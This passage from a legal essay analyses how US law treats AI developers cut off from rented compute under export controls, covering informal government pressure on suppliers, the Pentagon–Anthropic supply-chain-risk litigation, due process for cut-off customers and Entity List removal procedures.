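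Another statute, the Federal Tort Claims Act, lets people claim damages from the United States for many ordinary wrongs by its employees. It excludes claims for interference with contract rights, the claim that most obviously fits what the official in the Ohio example did. ECRA also exempts export-control decisions from the APA's provisions on judicial review, so a customer challenging a rule or letter has to argue that BIS violated the Constitution or exceeded its powers.

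Even if the start-up wins against BIS, it might not get its service back. A court can cancel a letter or forbid an official to threaten a supplier, but it would need a separate legal ground to make the supplier take the start-up back. AWS or Google could comply with the judgment and still end the contract on 30 days' notice.

### Whether courts should widen the test

The dissenters in Jackson's case made arguments that apply well to compute. Justice William Douglas objected that the majority had judged each link between the state and the utility too weak on its own, when it should have considered them together. Justice Thurgood Marshall accepted that private companies should be free from constitutional duties where that preserves variety and choice, but saw no such benefit from "the only electric company in town". He also warned that the majority's reasoning would seem to protect a utility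 that refused to serve Black customers.

Adding up a compute supplier's links to the government, as Douglas wanted, would mean considering BIS's definitions, penalties and required checks together with the small number of rival suppliers. Justice Sonia Sotomayor's dissent in *Halleck* offers a narrower approach. She distinguished a company that enters a market and is then regulated from one that the government has asked to do a public job, and argued that a company that takes over a job from the government should also take on the constitutional duties that come with it. A supplier acts for itself when it sets prices, but it is closer to acting for the government when it works out whether a customer has a Chinese parent company.

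Some support for a broader test comes from groups worried about free speech. The American Constitution Society's *Manhattan Community Access Corp. v. Halleck* criticises the Supreme Court for putting property interests above speech. From a different political direction, The Rutherford Institute's *Ninth Circuit Refuses to Hold Facebook Accountable for Working With the Government* argues that a company that works with officials to suppress opinions should be accountable as a government actor.

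Their opponents fear that a broad test would leave very little private choice. Doctors and grocers also work under detailed regulation, and few people want a court to decide whether a grocer gave a customer due process. Justice Lewis Powell, dissenting in *Lugar*, complained that the oil dealer had become a defendant in a constitutional lawsuit for using a procedure that dated from at least 1819 and that no court had questioned. A supplier would be in a worse position, since BIS could punish it for keeping a customer and the customer could sue it for cutting off service without a hearing. If the supplier held a hearing, a customer that was a front for a foreign military could keep training its model in the meantime.

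A broad test would also restrict refusals unrelated to export controls, such as Microsoft's partial cut-off of the Israeli intelligence unit. If regulation made Microsoft a state actor in everything it did, the company might have to defend that decision under constitutional rules written for governments.

These are good reasons not to treat suppliers as state actors in general. They are weaker against a test limited to findings that a supplier makes under the government's definitions and under threat of its penalties. Deciding whether a fund in Shenzhen is a company's ultimate parent, for example, does not involve the supplier's freedom of conscience. But the courts have shown little interest in making this distinction, and without damages a customer would gain mainly a right to be heard.

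A legislature or agency can provide that right without waiting for the courts. Pennsylvania's insurers were not state actors, yet a worker whose insurer stopped paying could expect an independent review within about 30 days. The reviewer resolved doubts in the worker's favour. If the worker won, the insurer had to pay the bill with 10% annual interest and cover the cost of the review.

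## Informal government pressure on suppliers

Pennsylvania could add a review procedure because a statute set out when insurers could stop paying, but no statute covers an official phoning a cloud company to complain about a customer.

Officials often ask companies for help, and most of these requests are lawful. A detective may ask a bank to watch for a fugitive, and a governor may urge businesses to shun a group she dislikes. An official breaks the law if she threatens a company with government power to suppress someone else's speech. Courts developed this rule in cases about books, advertisements and political campaigns. It is hard to apply to compute restrictions, because renting chips may not be speech.

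### Persuasion and coercion

In 1956 Rhode Island created a commission to protect young people from obscene books. The commission could not ban a book or fine a bookseller, but it sent distributors lists of titles it objected to, thanked them in advance for their cooperation, and reminded them that it could recommend prosecutions to the attorney general. It also gave the lists to local police, and an officer usually visited the wholesaler Max Silverstein to ask what he had done about the listed books. Silverstein withdrew the books, and four publishers sued.

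The Supreme Court ruled for the publishers in *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963), even though the commission had sent its notices to their distributor, Silverstein, who was legally free to ignore them. Justice William Brennan reasoned that people do not lightly disregard officials' "thinly veiled threats" of prosecution. The publishers were in the same position as a compute customer whose supplier comes under government pressure. Brennan still allowed officials to consult a distributor if they genuinely meant to help him obey the law.

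*NRA v. Vullo* (2024) concerned Maria Vullo, who ran the New York department that regulates insurers and banks. The NRA, a gun-rights group, alleged that she met executives from the Lloyd's insurance market after the 2018 school shooting in Parkland, Florida. It said she told them that they had broken some technical rules, and that she would be less interested in pursuing this if they stopped insuring gun groups. She later sent insurers and banks letters urging them to consider the reputational risk of dealing with the NRA.

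All nine justices agreed that this, if true, was unlawful coercion. Justice Sonia Sotomayor wrote that a plaintiff must plausibly allege conduct that, in context, could reasonably be understood as a threat of adverse government action to punish or suppress the plaintiff's speech. Vullo could criticise the NRA as harshly as she liked and try to persuade others to avoid it.

The Court distinguished threats from persuasion using four factors that lower courts had developed, none of them decisive. One is the official's tone, though the Rhode Island commission lost despite thanking the companies it wrote to. Another is the official's power over the company. In *Kennedy v. Warren* (2023), the Ninth Circuit considered a letter in which Senator Elizabeth Warren asked Amazon to review how its algorithms promoted a book that she said spread misinformation about COVID-19. The judges treated the letter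 as persuasion, partly because a single senator cannot punish Amazon.

Courts also ask whether the company felt threatened. The NRA alleged that the chairman of its insurance broker had phoned in distress to say that the firm had to drop the NRA or risk losing its New York licence. The last factor is whether the official mentioned any consequences. An offer of leniency can count as a threat, because it implies harsher treatment for a company that refuses. If a BIS official offered to speed up a supplier's export licence in return for the supplier dropping a customer that had criticised the department, the offer would closely resemble what Vullo allegedly did.

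The NRA's victory has brought it no damages from Vullo. In July 2025 the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers New York, held that she was immune. It reasoned that no earlier case had clearly established that pressure on insurers, whose own business was not expressive, could violate the NRA's rights.

### The sheriff and the credit cards

Payment companies resemble compute suppliers more than booksellers do. They serve businesses of every kind, few rivals can replace them, and a customer they drop may be unable to operate.

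In 2015 Tom Dart, the sheriff of Cook County, Illinois, wanted to shut down the adult section of Backpage, a classified-advertising website that he said promoted prostitution and trafficking. He had already sued a similar site, Craigslist, and lost. He wrote to Visa and Mastercard on official stationery, told them to "cease and desist" from letting people use their cards on Backpage, and mentioned the federal law on money laundering. Within days, both companies stopped allowing their cards to be used on the site.

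Sheriff Dart did not regulate card companies and could not bring a federal prosecution. But Judge Richard Posner, writing for the Seventh Circuit in *Backpage.com v. Dart* (2015), held that such a letter from a law-enforcement officer was still a threat. Posner gave little weight to Visa's sworn statement that it did not feel threatened, because an executive was unlikely to admit being afraid of the sheriff and an internal email at one of the card companies had described the approach as blackmail.

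The card companies had little reason to resist the sheriff, because Backpage earned them little and a public fight might cost them more. A cloud company waiting for export licences has even less reason to defend a small customer, or to admit afterwards why it gave in.

The court ordered Dart to stop and to send the card companies a copy of its order, but it did not require them to resume serving Backpage. Federal authorities seized the site in 2018 and later won convictions against several of the people who ran it. Posner's ruling did not depend on Backpage being innocent, because some of its adult advertisements were lawful and Dart had tried to suppress them all without going to court.

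### Tracing a cut-off to an official

Dart signed his letter and Visa reacted at once, so the cause of the cut-off was clear. Most plaintiffs have much weaker evidence of causation. In *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024), two states and five social media users sought an injunction to stop federal officials from pressing platforms to remove posts, mainly about COVID-19 and elections. Although the plaintiffs had thousands of pages of emails, some of them angry, the Supreme Court held six to three that they lacked standing, meaning that their connection to the dispute was too weak for a court to hear it.

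Justice Amy Coney Barrett wrote that each plaintiff had to link a particular restriction to a particular official's pressure on the platform that imposed it. This was difficult because the platforms had their own rules and reasons to enforce them, and had begun restricting some of this material before the officials contacted them. Since the plaintiffs wanted an injunction, they also had to show that official pressure was likely to cause more restrictions soon, and the officials' contacts with the platforms had largely subsided. Justice Samuel Alito complained in dissent that officials would learn that a coercive campaign may succeed if it is sophisticated enough.

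Proving that government pressure caused a supplier to suspend an account is hardest when the supplier was already worried about penalties. A supplier that feared export penalties, for example, can plausibly say that it would have suspended the account even if no official had called.

Some officials make it easier for plaintiffs to link a company's decision to government pressure by publicly announcing their demands. In October 2025, Apple removed ICEBlock, an app for reporting sightings of immigration officers, and Attorney General Pam Bondi announced that her department had demanded the removal. The developer sued two months later.

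The government settled the *Murthy* litigation in March 2026. It accepted a ten-year order that bars the Surgeon General and two federal agencies from threatening social media companies to make them suppress the plaintiffs' lawful speech. The order does not bind the Commerce Department or protect the customers of any other companies.

Officials can also put pressure on a company through those who do business with it. In March 2025, President Trump ordered agencies to make federal contractors disclose any dealings with Perkins Coie, a law firm that had represented his political opponents, and to end contracts with its clients where the law allowed. Clients began to leave the firm. Judge Beryl Howell struck down the order in May 2025, and three other law firms had won similar cases by the end of June. The government appealed. In February 2026, the Pentagon tried something similar with an AI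 developer.

### The Pentagon, its contractors and Anthropic

US defence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024. In late 2025 the Pentagon, which now calls itself the Department of War, asked Anthropic to accept a contract term allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and on mass surveillance of Americans. On February 24, 2026, Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company three days to drop those too. He threatened to designate it a supply-chain risk if it refused, or perhaps to invoke the Defense Production Act to make it provide Claude without the restrictions. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, publicly refused on February 26.

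The next day Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth then announced on X that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity with Anthropic". Amazon and Google supply Anthropic with compute, and both have contracts with the Pentagon. If the post was taken literally, they would have had to choose between the Pentagon and one of their largest AI customers.

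Hegseth had no legal power to order the ban, as the government later conceded, but his post still worried Anthropic's customers. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) records that more than a hundred business customers contacted Anthropic in alarm, and that a partner with a multi-million-dollar contract switched to a rival's model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration. Anthropic expected to lose between half and all of its revenue from defence contractors and related clients. Judge Rita Lin pointed out that the Pentagon could enforce the ban by quietly declining to give contracts to companies that ignored it. Neither Amazon nor Google is known to have cut Anthropic off, and Lin suspended the ban within a month. In her March decision, *Anthropic vs DoW Preliminary Injunction Ruling*, she observed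 that the ban would have disqualified a defence contractor for using Claude in its customer-service chatbot.

In August 2026 Lin ruled for Anthropic on nearly all its claims, including the First Amendment claim. The government argued that the dispute was about contract terms, not speech. Lin replied that the Supreme Court had rejected a similar argument about "business practices and relationships" in *Vullo*, and that Anthropic had been speaking publicly about the limits of military AI. She found plenty of evidence that officials wanted to punish the company for those public statements. Hegseth had attacked its "arrogance" and "rhetoric", and the four-page memo justifying the designation cited Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press".

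Lin also doubted that officials believed in the danger. Hegseth had considered forcing Anthropic to supply the military, and the day after he signed the formal designation, the official who wrote the memo told Amodei that they were "very close" to a deal. The memo warned that Anthropic might disable Claude during a military operation, but the government offered no evidence that the company could access a model once the military had installed it. The statute Hegseth had used, section 3252 of title 10 of the US Code, covers the risk that "an adversary" will sabotage or subvert a system. Lin held that a company openly insisting on contract terms is not an adversary. She set aside the designation and the wider ban, but left the Pentagon free to stop buying Claude.

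### The appeals court disagrees

Hegseth had also excluded Anthropic under a second statute, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. Only the federal appeals court in Washington can review exclusions under that act. In April it refused to suspend the exclusion, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The court contrasted the "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company with judges managing military technology during a war. On September 25 it upheld the exclusion by two votes to one.

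The 2018 statute covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product to disrupt or deny its use. In the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the restrictions Anthropic builds into Claude had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. He added that a dispute over an operation abroad had left the Pentagon unsure whether Claude would perform. In his view, the statute depends on "*what* Anthropic does, not *why*", so it does not require bad intentions.

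Katsas accepted that Anthropic's advocacy was protected speech and that the exclusion harmed the company, but he saw no causal link between the advocacy and the exclusion. Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026) reproduces his chronology. Anthropic had campaigned for limits on AI since its founding, but the Pentagon still included it in a $200 million contract in July 2025. Amodei published a long article on AI weapons in January 2026, and the Pentagon went on negotiating. It acted only after Anthropic had finally refused the term. Katsas concluded that, despite Hegseth's language, "[t]he nub of this dispute was contractual."

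Lin noticed that Hegseth first threatened the designation after the argument became public, and carried it out the day after Amodei's statement. But that statement both criticized the government publicly and refused to sign, so the timing fits a response to either. *Of Free Speech Claims and Supply Chain Risks* (Calvert, 2026) described Anthropic as claiming it was punished for expressing its position and for sticking to it. Katsas thought a court could separate the two.

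His explanation is plausible for the exclusion he was reviewing, which covers the Pentagon's own contracts and their subcontracts. A buyer can insist on terms, and Thayer (2026) argued in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* that Lin had given too little weight to the uncertainty created when an essential AI vendor keeps control over lawful military uses. The same reasoning does not explain Hegseth's wider ban. A contractor's chatbot has nothing to do with the terms on which the military uses Claude, so it is hard to see any purpose for the ban except to punish Anthropic.

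Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented on the meaning of the statute and did not reach the First Amendment. She thought Congress had been concerned with "nefarious actors" who subvert systems by deception. According to CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), she warned that the majority's reading would cover any contractor willing and able to enforce restrictions that the Pentagon considered unreasonable. CCIA is a technology trade group that supported Anthropic in the case. Cloud companies have reason to share Henderson's concern because their terms also restrict what customers may do. Microsoft enforced such terms when it cut off some services to an Israeli intelligence unit, and on the majority's reading, a supplier that did the same to the Pentagon might be excluded.

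At the hearing, Anthropic's lawyer had argued that the government could simply decline to buy Claude, according to Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026). On October 13 the company asked all the court's active judges to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling exposes US companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. Law360's *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic* reported that former CIA director Leon Panetta, other former security officials and a group of Catholic theologians supported the request.

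The court had not announced by November 20 whether it would rehear the case. That day, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that it probably would, citing three major cases since 2018 in which the court had reversed earlier rulings that favoured the executive. The exclusion stands until the court acts.

### The phone call about the start-up

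The Commerce official who phoned about the start-up was much more discreet than Hegseth or Dart. She said only that it was thought to be Chinese-owned and that her department would be glad to see it gone.

| Factor | *Vullo*, as the NRA alleged | *Backpage* | The call about the start-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tone | A private offer of leniency, then public advice | A written demand on official stationery | A polite wish, on the phone |
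| Power over the company | Could investigate, fine and license insurers | None directly | Her department licenses the supplier's chip exports and can penalise it |
| The company's reaction | A broker feared for its licence | Both card companies withdrew within days | The supplier suspended the account without checking |
| Consequences mentioned | Enforcement against those who kept the NRA | Possible liability for money laundering | None |

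The start-up's best evidence of government pressure is the power of the official's department over export licences. The supplier's head of compliance knows without being told that a licence can take three weeks or nine months. The supplier also took the official's word for it, which suggests fear but may only show trust.

The government has a good defence of informal pressure. Officials sometimes know from intelligence they cannot publish that a customer is a front for a foreign military, and a responsible supplier would want to be told. If courts treated every warning from a regulator as a threat, officials might keep quiet or send formal letters backed by penalties. *Bantam Books* also protects consultation that helps a company obey the law.

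But the November rule on remote access does not seem to cover chips in Ohio, so the official was not helping the supplier obey it. She also went further than a warning required by telling the supplier what result the department wanted. If she had said only that the start-up might be Chinese-owned and that the supplier should check, the supplier could have looked at the ownership record and found the mistake. A court that knew these facts could reasonably find coercion, although the lack of any stated consequence would make it a close case.

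The start-up would first need evidence of the call, which the supplier's email did not mention. Its best chance of getting that evidence may be to sue the supplier for breach of contract and obtain the supplier's internal records in that lawsuit. *Murthy* would then be less of an obstacle than it was for the social media users, because the start-up could point to one call, one supplier and a suspension still in force. The start-up would still have to persuade the court that the supplier would probably restore its access if the official withdrew her request.

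The start-up would then face a bigger problem, because *Vullo* forbids threats made to punish or suppress speech, and the official was worried about who owned the start-up, not what it had said.

### Whether renting compute is speech

The start-up could argue that using compute is a form of speech. The Supreme Court has held that both creating and publishing information are speech, and developers train language models to produce words. In *Minneapolis Star* (1983), the Court struck down a special Minnesota tax on the paper and ink that newspapers used, although paper and ink alone express nothing. A government that can cut off the chips needed to train a model can prevent the model from existing, which gives it more control than a tax on ink would.

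The opposing argument is that renting out chips is ordinary conduct rather than speech. Customers use the same chips to design drugs, forecast the weather and recommend videos, and a training run consists of an enormous number of multiplications and additions. The Court has allowed governments to regulate ordinary conduct even when this hinders speech. In *Arcara v. Cloud Books* (1986), it let New York close an adult bookshop because of prostitution on the premises. Selling books did not give the owner a First Amendment defence because the law was unrelated to bookselling, whereas Minnesota had singled out the press.

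Courts have not even settled whether a finished model's output is protected speech. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida hearing a lawsuit over a teenager's suicide said she was not yet prepared to hold that a chatbot's output is speech.

Winning this argument might not be enough for the start-up either. In January 2025 the Supreme Court unanimously upheld, on national-security grounds, a law that barred app stores and hosting companies from serving TikTok unless its Chinese parent company sold it. The Court assumed, without deciding, that the First Amendment applied. A restriction based on a developer's foreign ownership could survive in the same way. But Congress had passed the TikTok law after years of investigation, and a court would have less reason to defer to a phone call. The start-up can at least raise the argument because it is American, whereas a foreign company operating abroad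 has no First Amendment rights.

The better view is that renting compute is generally commercial conduct, and that the First Amendment protects a customer when the official's reason concerns speech. In *Vullo* the insurance was not speech, but the Court was willing to protect the NRA because Vullo had allegedly used insurance to punish its advocacy. If an official got a developer cut off for criticising export policy, or because she disliked its chatbot's political answers, the developer would have a strong claim whatever it was using the chips for. The start-up with the misread ownership record would not have a strong First Amendment claim, because it was not cut off over speech.

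The law protects a developer better against an official who pressures its chip suppliers out of dislike for its opinions than against one who does so because of a mistake, although the developer loses access to the same chips in either case.

### What remains without the First Amendment

The start-up could turn to the Administrative Procedure Act, which forbids agencies to impose sanctions that no law authorises. Lin relied on this provision against several agencies that had dropped Anthropic on the president's instructions. An official who had not invoked an export power would have trouble claiming the Export Control Reform Act's exemption from such challenges.

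However, the APA generally lets courts review only an agency's final action. Lin treated Hegseth's post on X as final because the head of the department had issued it, in unqualified terms and with immediate effect. The Commerce official is a subordinate who expressed a wish. A court would probably find no final action to review, so the APA offers the least protection against the most informal kind of pressure.

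If the official coerced the supplier, the start-up could also argue that the suspension was the government's own act under *Blum* and that the start-up was therefore entitled to due process. Courts recognise a related claim when the government damages someone's reputation and also takes away a legal right or status. Lin accepted such a claim from Anthropic, which had lost its right to compete for federal work. The start-up's claim is weaker because it lost a private contract and the official insulted it only in private.

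In 2013, federal regulators began pressing banks over high-risk customers, in what became known as Operation Choke Point. Payday lenders sued in 2014, alleging that the regulators had privately pushed banks to close their accounts. The lenders could not rely on *Bantam Books* because lending money at high interest is not speech. A federal judge in Washington dismissed their APA claims but let their due process claims proceed. In 2017 she denied a preliminary injunction because the lenders had not shown that they were likely to win. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, one of the regulators, settled in 2019, five years after the lenders sued, and acknowledged that some of its employees had acted contrary to its policies.

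## Notice, reasons and appeal for customers who are cut off

A customer that can trace a cut-off to the government can argue, as the payday lenders did over Operation Choke Point, that officials denied it due process. It may not get its chips back, but it could get an explanation and a chance to respond.

Suppose this time that BIS misreads the ownership record. It sends the supplier an "is informed" letter naming the start-up, and the supplier suspends the start-up's account within the hour. Because BIS chose the target, the start-up has a good argument that the suspension was state action. A court would then ask whether the suspension deprived the start-up of liberty or property in the constitutional sense. If so, it would decide how much procedure the start-up should have received, and when.

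### Whether rented chips are property

Property here includes any benefit that someone has a legal claim to keep, and courts look for that claim in ordinary law such as contract. In *Memphis Light, Gas & Water Division v. Craft* (1978), a utility repeatedly cut off a couple's gas and electricity during a dispute over bills. The city owned this utility, unlike the one that disconnected Catherine Jackson. State law let it disconnect people only for good cause, so the Supreme Court held that the couple had a property interest in staying connected. Before cutting them off, the utility should have told them how to dispute the bill and let them speak to an employee who could correct it.

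A cloud customer's claim is weaker. Under an ordinary AWS or Google contract, a court might say that the customer is entitled only to 30 days' notice. A developer that has reserved 1,000 chips for a year has a stronger claim. Under any of these contracts, the start-up owns its code, training data and half-finished model, so its best argument may be that the suspension shut it out of its own files.

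The start-up could also claim a liberty interest based on its reputation and legal status, as Anthropic did. Nine days before Anthropic's August victory, the D.C. Circuit accepted a similar argument from Hesai, a Chinese maker of laser sensors that the Pentagon had put on a public list of Chinese military companies. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, the appeals court found that the label both hurt Hesai's reputation and made it ineligible for certain government contracts. An "is informed" letter is confidential, so the start-up would struggle to show public disgrace unless BIS had told others.

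### Eldridge's disability benefits

The usual test for how much procedure someone is owed comes from *Mathews v. Eldridge* (Powell, 1976), a case about disability benefits. Judges must weigh the private interest at stake against the government's interest, including the cost and trouble of extra procedure. They must also consider how likely the existing procedure is to produce a mistake and how much additional safeguards would help.

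Eldridge had received disability benefits since 1968. In 1972 a state agency sent him a questionnaire, obtained reports from his doctor and a psychiatric consultant, and wrote that it thought his disability had ended. It gave reasons and offered him time to send more evidence. He disputed part of the letter, but the government stopped his benefits. He argued that he should have had an evidentiary hearing before his benefits stopped, as *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970) had required for people losing welfare payments.

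The Court disagreed. People on welfare may have nothing else to live on, whereas disability benefits do not depend on need. Eldridge would also receive all the withheld money if he won later. The decision to stop his benefits rested mainly on doctors' written reports, so a hearing would add less than in a case that depends on whether someone is telling the truth. Powell did accept that a possible wait of more than a year for a final decision counted in Eldridge's favour.

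Governments often cite this case for the principle that a full hearing can wait. But before his payments stopped, Eldridge received a warning, a statement of reasons and a chance to reply, and the agency's procedure entitled him to see his file. The start-up received only a two-line email. A court could refuse it a full hearing, as in Eldridge's case, and still find that BIS owed it much more than that.

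### A hearing before or after the suspension

The start-up's private interest is larger than Eldridge's in one respect, because even if it wins, it can recover very little of its losses from the supplier or the government. But its hardship is less severe than that of a family with no food, and courts have been more willing to let businesses wait. Still, a start-up with four months of cash might not survive a five-month wait.

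The risk of error is high when BIS relies on one ownership record and nobody shows it to the company concerned, but it would be easy to reduce. The evidence of who owns the start-up is in share registers and voting agreements, which it could email the same day, so a written exchange would be nearly as useful as an oral hearing. Judge Lin made a similar point about Anthropic. The Pentagon's main fear rested on a misunderstanding of how Claude works, and she thought the company could easily have cleared it up if asked.

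The government's interest depends on how much harm a prohibited customer could do while officials read its reply. If the exchange takes five days, the customer's 120,000 chip-hours over that time are worth $276,000 at $2.30 each. A lawful customer loses the use of them if the supplier suspends service first, and a prohibited customer gets to use them if the supplier waits. They equal about 4% of the roughly 2.8 million chip-hours that DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, reported using on similar chips to train its V3 model in 2024.

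Let p be the probability that the customer is prohibited, L the loss to a lawful customer from five days' suspension, and H the harm a prohibited customer does with five extra days. Hearing the customer first is the better policy when:

(1 − p) × L > p × H

If there is a 1% chance that the customer is prohibited, the case for a prior hearing holds unless the five days would do more than about $27 million of harm. At 50%, that threshold falls to $276,000. The case is therefore strongest when the government's evidence is weakest. L leaves out idle staff and missed deadlines. Judges do not make this calculation, but the *Mathews* factors also favor a prior hearing more strongly when the evidence is weak.

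Courts often allow a suspension before a hearing if the hearing follows promptly. In *Barry v. Barchi* (1979), New York racing officials suspended a trainer for 15 days after his horse failed a drug test. The Supreme Court held that they could suspend him before a hearing because they had good grounds for suspicion, but ruled against them because nothing guaranteed him a hearing before most of the suspension had passed. On that reasoning, BIS could probably order a suspension first if it had solid evidence and a reason to hurry, but it would then have to give the start-up a hearing within days. Without a reason to hurry, it should write to the start-up before contacting the supplier.

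### Foreign customers

Most customers the November rule is aimed at could not bring this claim. A Chinese developer renting chips in Malaysia has no property or presence in the United States, and American courts do not extend due process to foreigners without either. Lin accepted that the government may often exclude a supplier without warning because the target is "a foreign actor lacking due process rights."

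A foreign organisation can acquire due process rights through substantial connections with the United States. In 2001 the D.C. Circuit found that the National Council of Resistance of Iran, an exile group with an office in Washington and a claim to a small American bank account, had such connections. A foreign developer that stores its model in Ohio could at least argue that it has them too, but renting computing capacity in an American supplier's Jakarta data centre is probably not enough.

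An American company with foreign owners has much less trouble claiming constitutional rights, as the leading case on secret evidence shows. The location of a customer's parent determines whether BIS requires a licence, but not whether the customer has those rights. A Singaporean company that has no Chinese owners, and that a supplier has misidentified as badly as the start-up, is therefore worse off than the American subsidiary of a company in Shanghai.

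### Evidence the customer may not see

Two Chinese nationals owned Ralls, an American corporation. In 2012 it bought four small companies that planned to build wind farms near a naval installation in Oregon. Only afterwards did it notify CFIUS, the group of federal departments that examines foreign purchases of American businesses. President Obama ordered Ralls to sell the companies, and the statute barred courts from reviewing his decision.

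In *Ralls Corp. v. Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States* (2014), the D.C. Circuit held that this bar did not stop Ralls from challenging the procedure. Judge Henderson, who dissented in Anthropic's case this September, wrote the opinion. Ralls owned the companies under Oregon law, and the government could not weaken that ownership by warning in advance that it might take the companies away. BIS could expect the same answer if it argued that cloud customers have weaker rights because they know export rules may change.

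Ralls had met officials, given a presentation and answered questions. Henderson held that this was not enough, because Ralls did not know what it had to rebut. The government should have told Ralls of the planned action, shown it the unclassified evidence and let it reply before the president decided. The government could withhold classified evidence. Henderson required these steps even though she was unsure that they would have changed the president's mind.

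On remand, a district judge ordered CFIUS to give Ralls the unclassified material and accept a written rebuttal, according to Wiley Rein's *Judge Orders CFIUS to Disclose Unclassified Information to Ralls*. The government then gave Ralls 3,487 pages, according to vLex's *US Government Produces Unclassified Documents in Litigation Regarding CFIUS Review*, and the two sides settled in 2015. Much of the evidence in a national-security case may therefore be unclassified.

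Few CFIUS investigations end in a presidential order. Wakeman (2014), in *Bringing More Due Process to CFIUS*, counted 168 full investigations between 2008 and 2012. Companies withdrew during 38 of them, and the president issued an order only against Ralls. A business that expects to lose may prefer to withdraw quietly. A cloud customer may not have that choice, because its supplier can drop it before any official has made a decision.

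Henderson took her rule from cases about the State Department's list of foreign terrorist organisations. If the department can show unclassified evidence to a group it accuses of terrorism, BIS will find it hard to explain why a software company should get less. In the Iranian group's case, the court also rejected the department's blanket claim that advance notice would endanger security, and required it to show why notice would do harm in that case.

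The Ninth Circuit went further in *Al Haramain Islamic Foundation v. Department of the Treasury* (2012). The Treasury had frozen an Oregon charity's assets without warning, which the court allowed because a charity that expects a freeze can move its money. But for years the Treasury did not tell the charity most of its reasons. The court held that the department should have considered giving the charity an unclassified summary of the secret evidence, or showing that evidence to a lawyer with a security clearance. The charity still lost, because the judges thought the evidence was so strong that better procedure would not have changed the result.

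Lin applied these cases to Anthropic. The government couldn't claim secrecy, since it had filed its whole record on the public docket. Her ruling may not be final, however. In September the D.C. Circuit found that the Pentagon's parallel exclusion of the company under the other statute did not violate the Constitution.

### Getting off the Entity List

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has a formal procedure for companies that want it to lift a restriction, but only companies named on the Entity List can use it. BIS regulations give a listed party the right to request removal (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2008). The company sends its reasons to the End-User Review Committee, which the Commerce Department chairs and which also includes the Departments of State, Defense, Energy and sometimes the Treasury.

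The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Supplement No. 5 to Part 744* makes it harder to remove a company from the list than to add one. The committee adds a company by majority vote but removes one only by unanimous vote. With four departments voting, three must agree to add a company, and any one of the four can block its removal. If each department independently had an 80% chance of favouring removal, all four would agree only 41% of the time, while at least three would agree 82% of the time. The true figures will differ because departments consult each other.

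The committee must vote within 30 days after its chair circulates a request, unless every member agrees to wait, but the chair has no deadline for circulating it. A department that disagrees with the result can appeal to a higher committee, then to a review board and finally to the president. The company cannot appeal. It receives a letter stating the decision and that it is final, and the rules do not require the letter to give reasons.

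It is hard to tell how often removal requests succeed, because the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) publishes a rule when it removes a company but no notice when it refuses. Some requests do succeed, and their speed seems to depend a good deal on who is asking. In October 2025 BIS listed several Chinese and Hong Kong subsidiaries of Arrow Electronics, a large American distributor, and agreed within two weeks to take them off. Sandvine, a Canadian company listed in February 2024 over internet surveillance in Egypt, needed about eight months and had to leave dozens of countries. Changji Esquel, a Chinese textile company listed in July 2020, was still listed two years later after asking for removal and suing. The committee also reviews the whole list every year, according to BIS, so a company could in principle come off without a request.

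None of this helps the start-up, because it is not on the list. The committee can also decide to inform an exporter by private letter instead of publishing a name, and the removal procedure applies only to published names. A company that BIS has publicly identified as a threat therefore has a clearer way to contest the finding than one that BIS has named in a private letter or that a supplier has mistaken for someone else.

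The start-up could try two general procedures. Anyone "directly and adversely affected" by an administrative action of BIS can appeal to the under secretary who runs the agency, normally within 45 days. The start-up might persuade him that a letter to its supplier affects it directly, if it learned of the letter in time. It could also ask BIS for an advisory opinion that it has no Chinese parent. BIS designed these opinions for exporters with questions about the rules. An opinion would not oblige the supplier to restore the account, but it would greatly reassure a compliance officer.

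### What ECRA leaves for the courts

A business harmed by an agency can ordinarily sue under the APA. The court then asks whether the agency had evidence, addressed the main objections and explained its decision. ECRA exempts BIS's functions under the act from this review.

Changji Esquel, which runs a spinning mill in Xinjiang, used the remaining route to challenge its listing by BIS. BIS had listed it for using the forced labour of Uyghurs and other Muslim minorities, which the company denied. Its lawyers argued that Congress had told Commerce to list companies over matters such as weapons and terrorism, and had mentioned human rights only in another part of the statute.

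A court can still stop an agency from acting beyond its legal powers (ultra vires). In *Changji Esquel Textile Co. Ltd. v. Raimondo*, Katsas (2022) held for the D.C. Circuit that the challenger must show that the agency plainly violated a specific, "clear and mandatory" prohibition in the statute. Changji could not point to such a prohibition, because Congress had given Commerce a general power to take other actions needed to carry out ECRA. Katsas, who later wrote the decision against Anthropic, repeated an earlier judge's comparison of these claims to a "Hail Mary pass", a desperate long throw at the end of a football game. The Supreme Court used the same comparison in *Nuclear Regulatory Commission v. Texas* in 2025.

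Changji also complained that BIS had not produced the "specific and articulable facts" that its own regulation requires for a listing. Katsas doubted that breaking a regulation could be ultra vires. In any case, he refused to examine whether the facts were right, since that would bring back the review Congress had removed.

This leaves the start-up with almost no case. BIS has mistaken a 6% investor for a parent company, and a court reviewing only for excess of power would not look into that factual error. Critics of the June letter to Anthropic would also have had trouble, because under *Changji* they would have had to show that the government's reading of "export" was patently wrong, not just that theirs was better.

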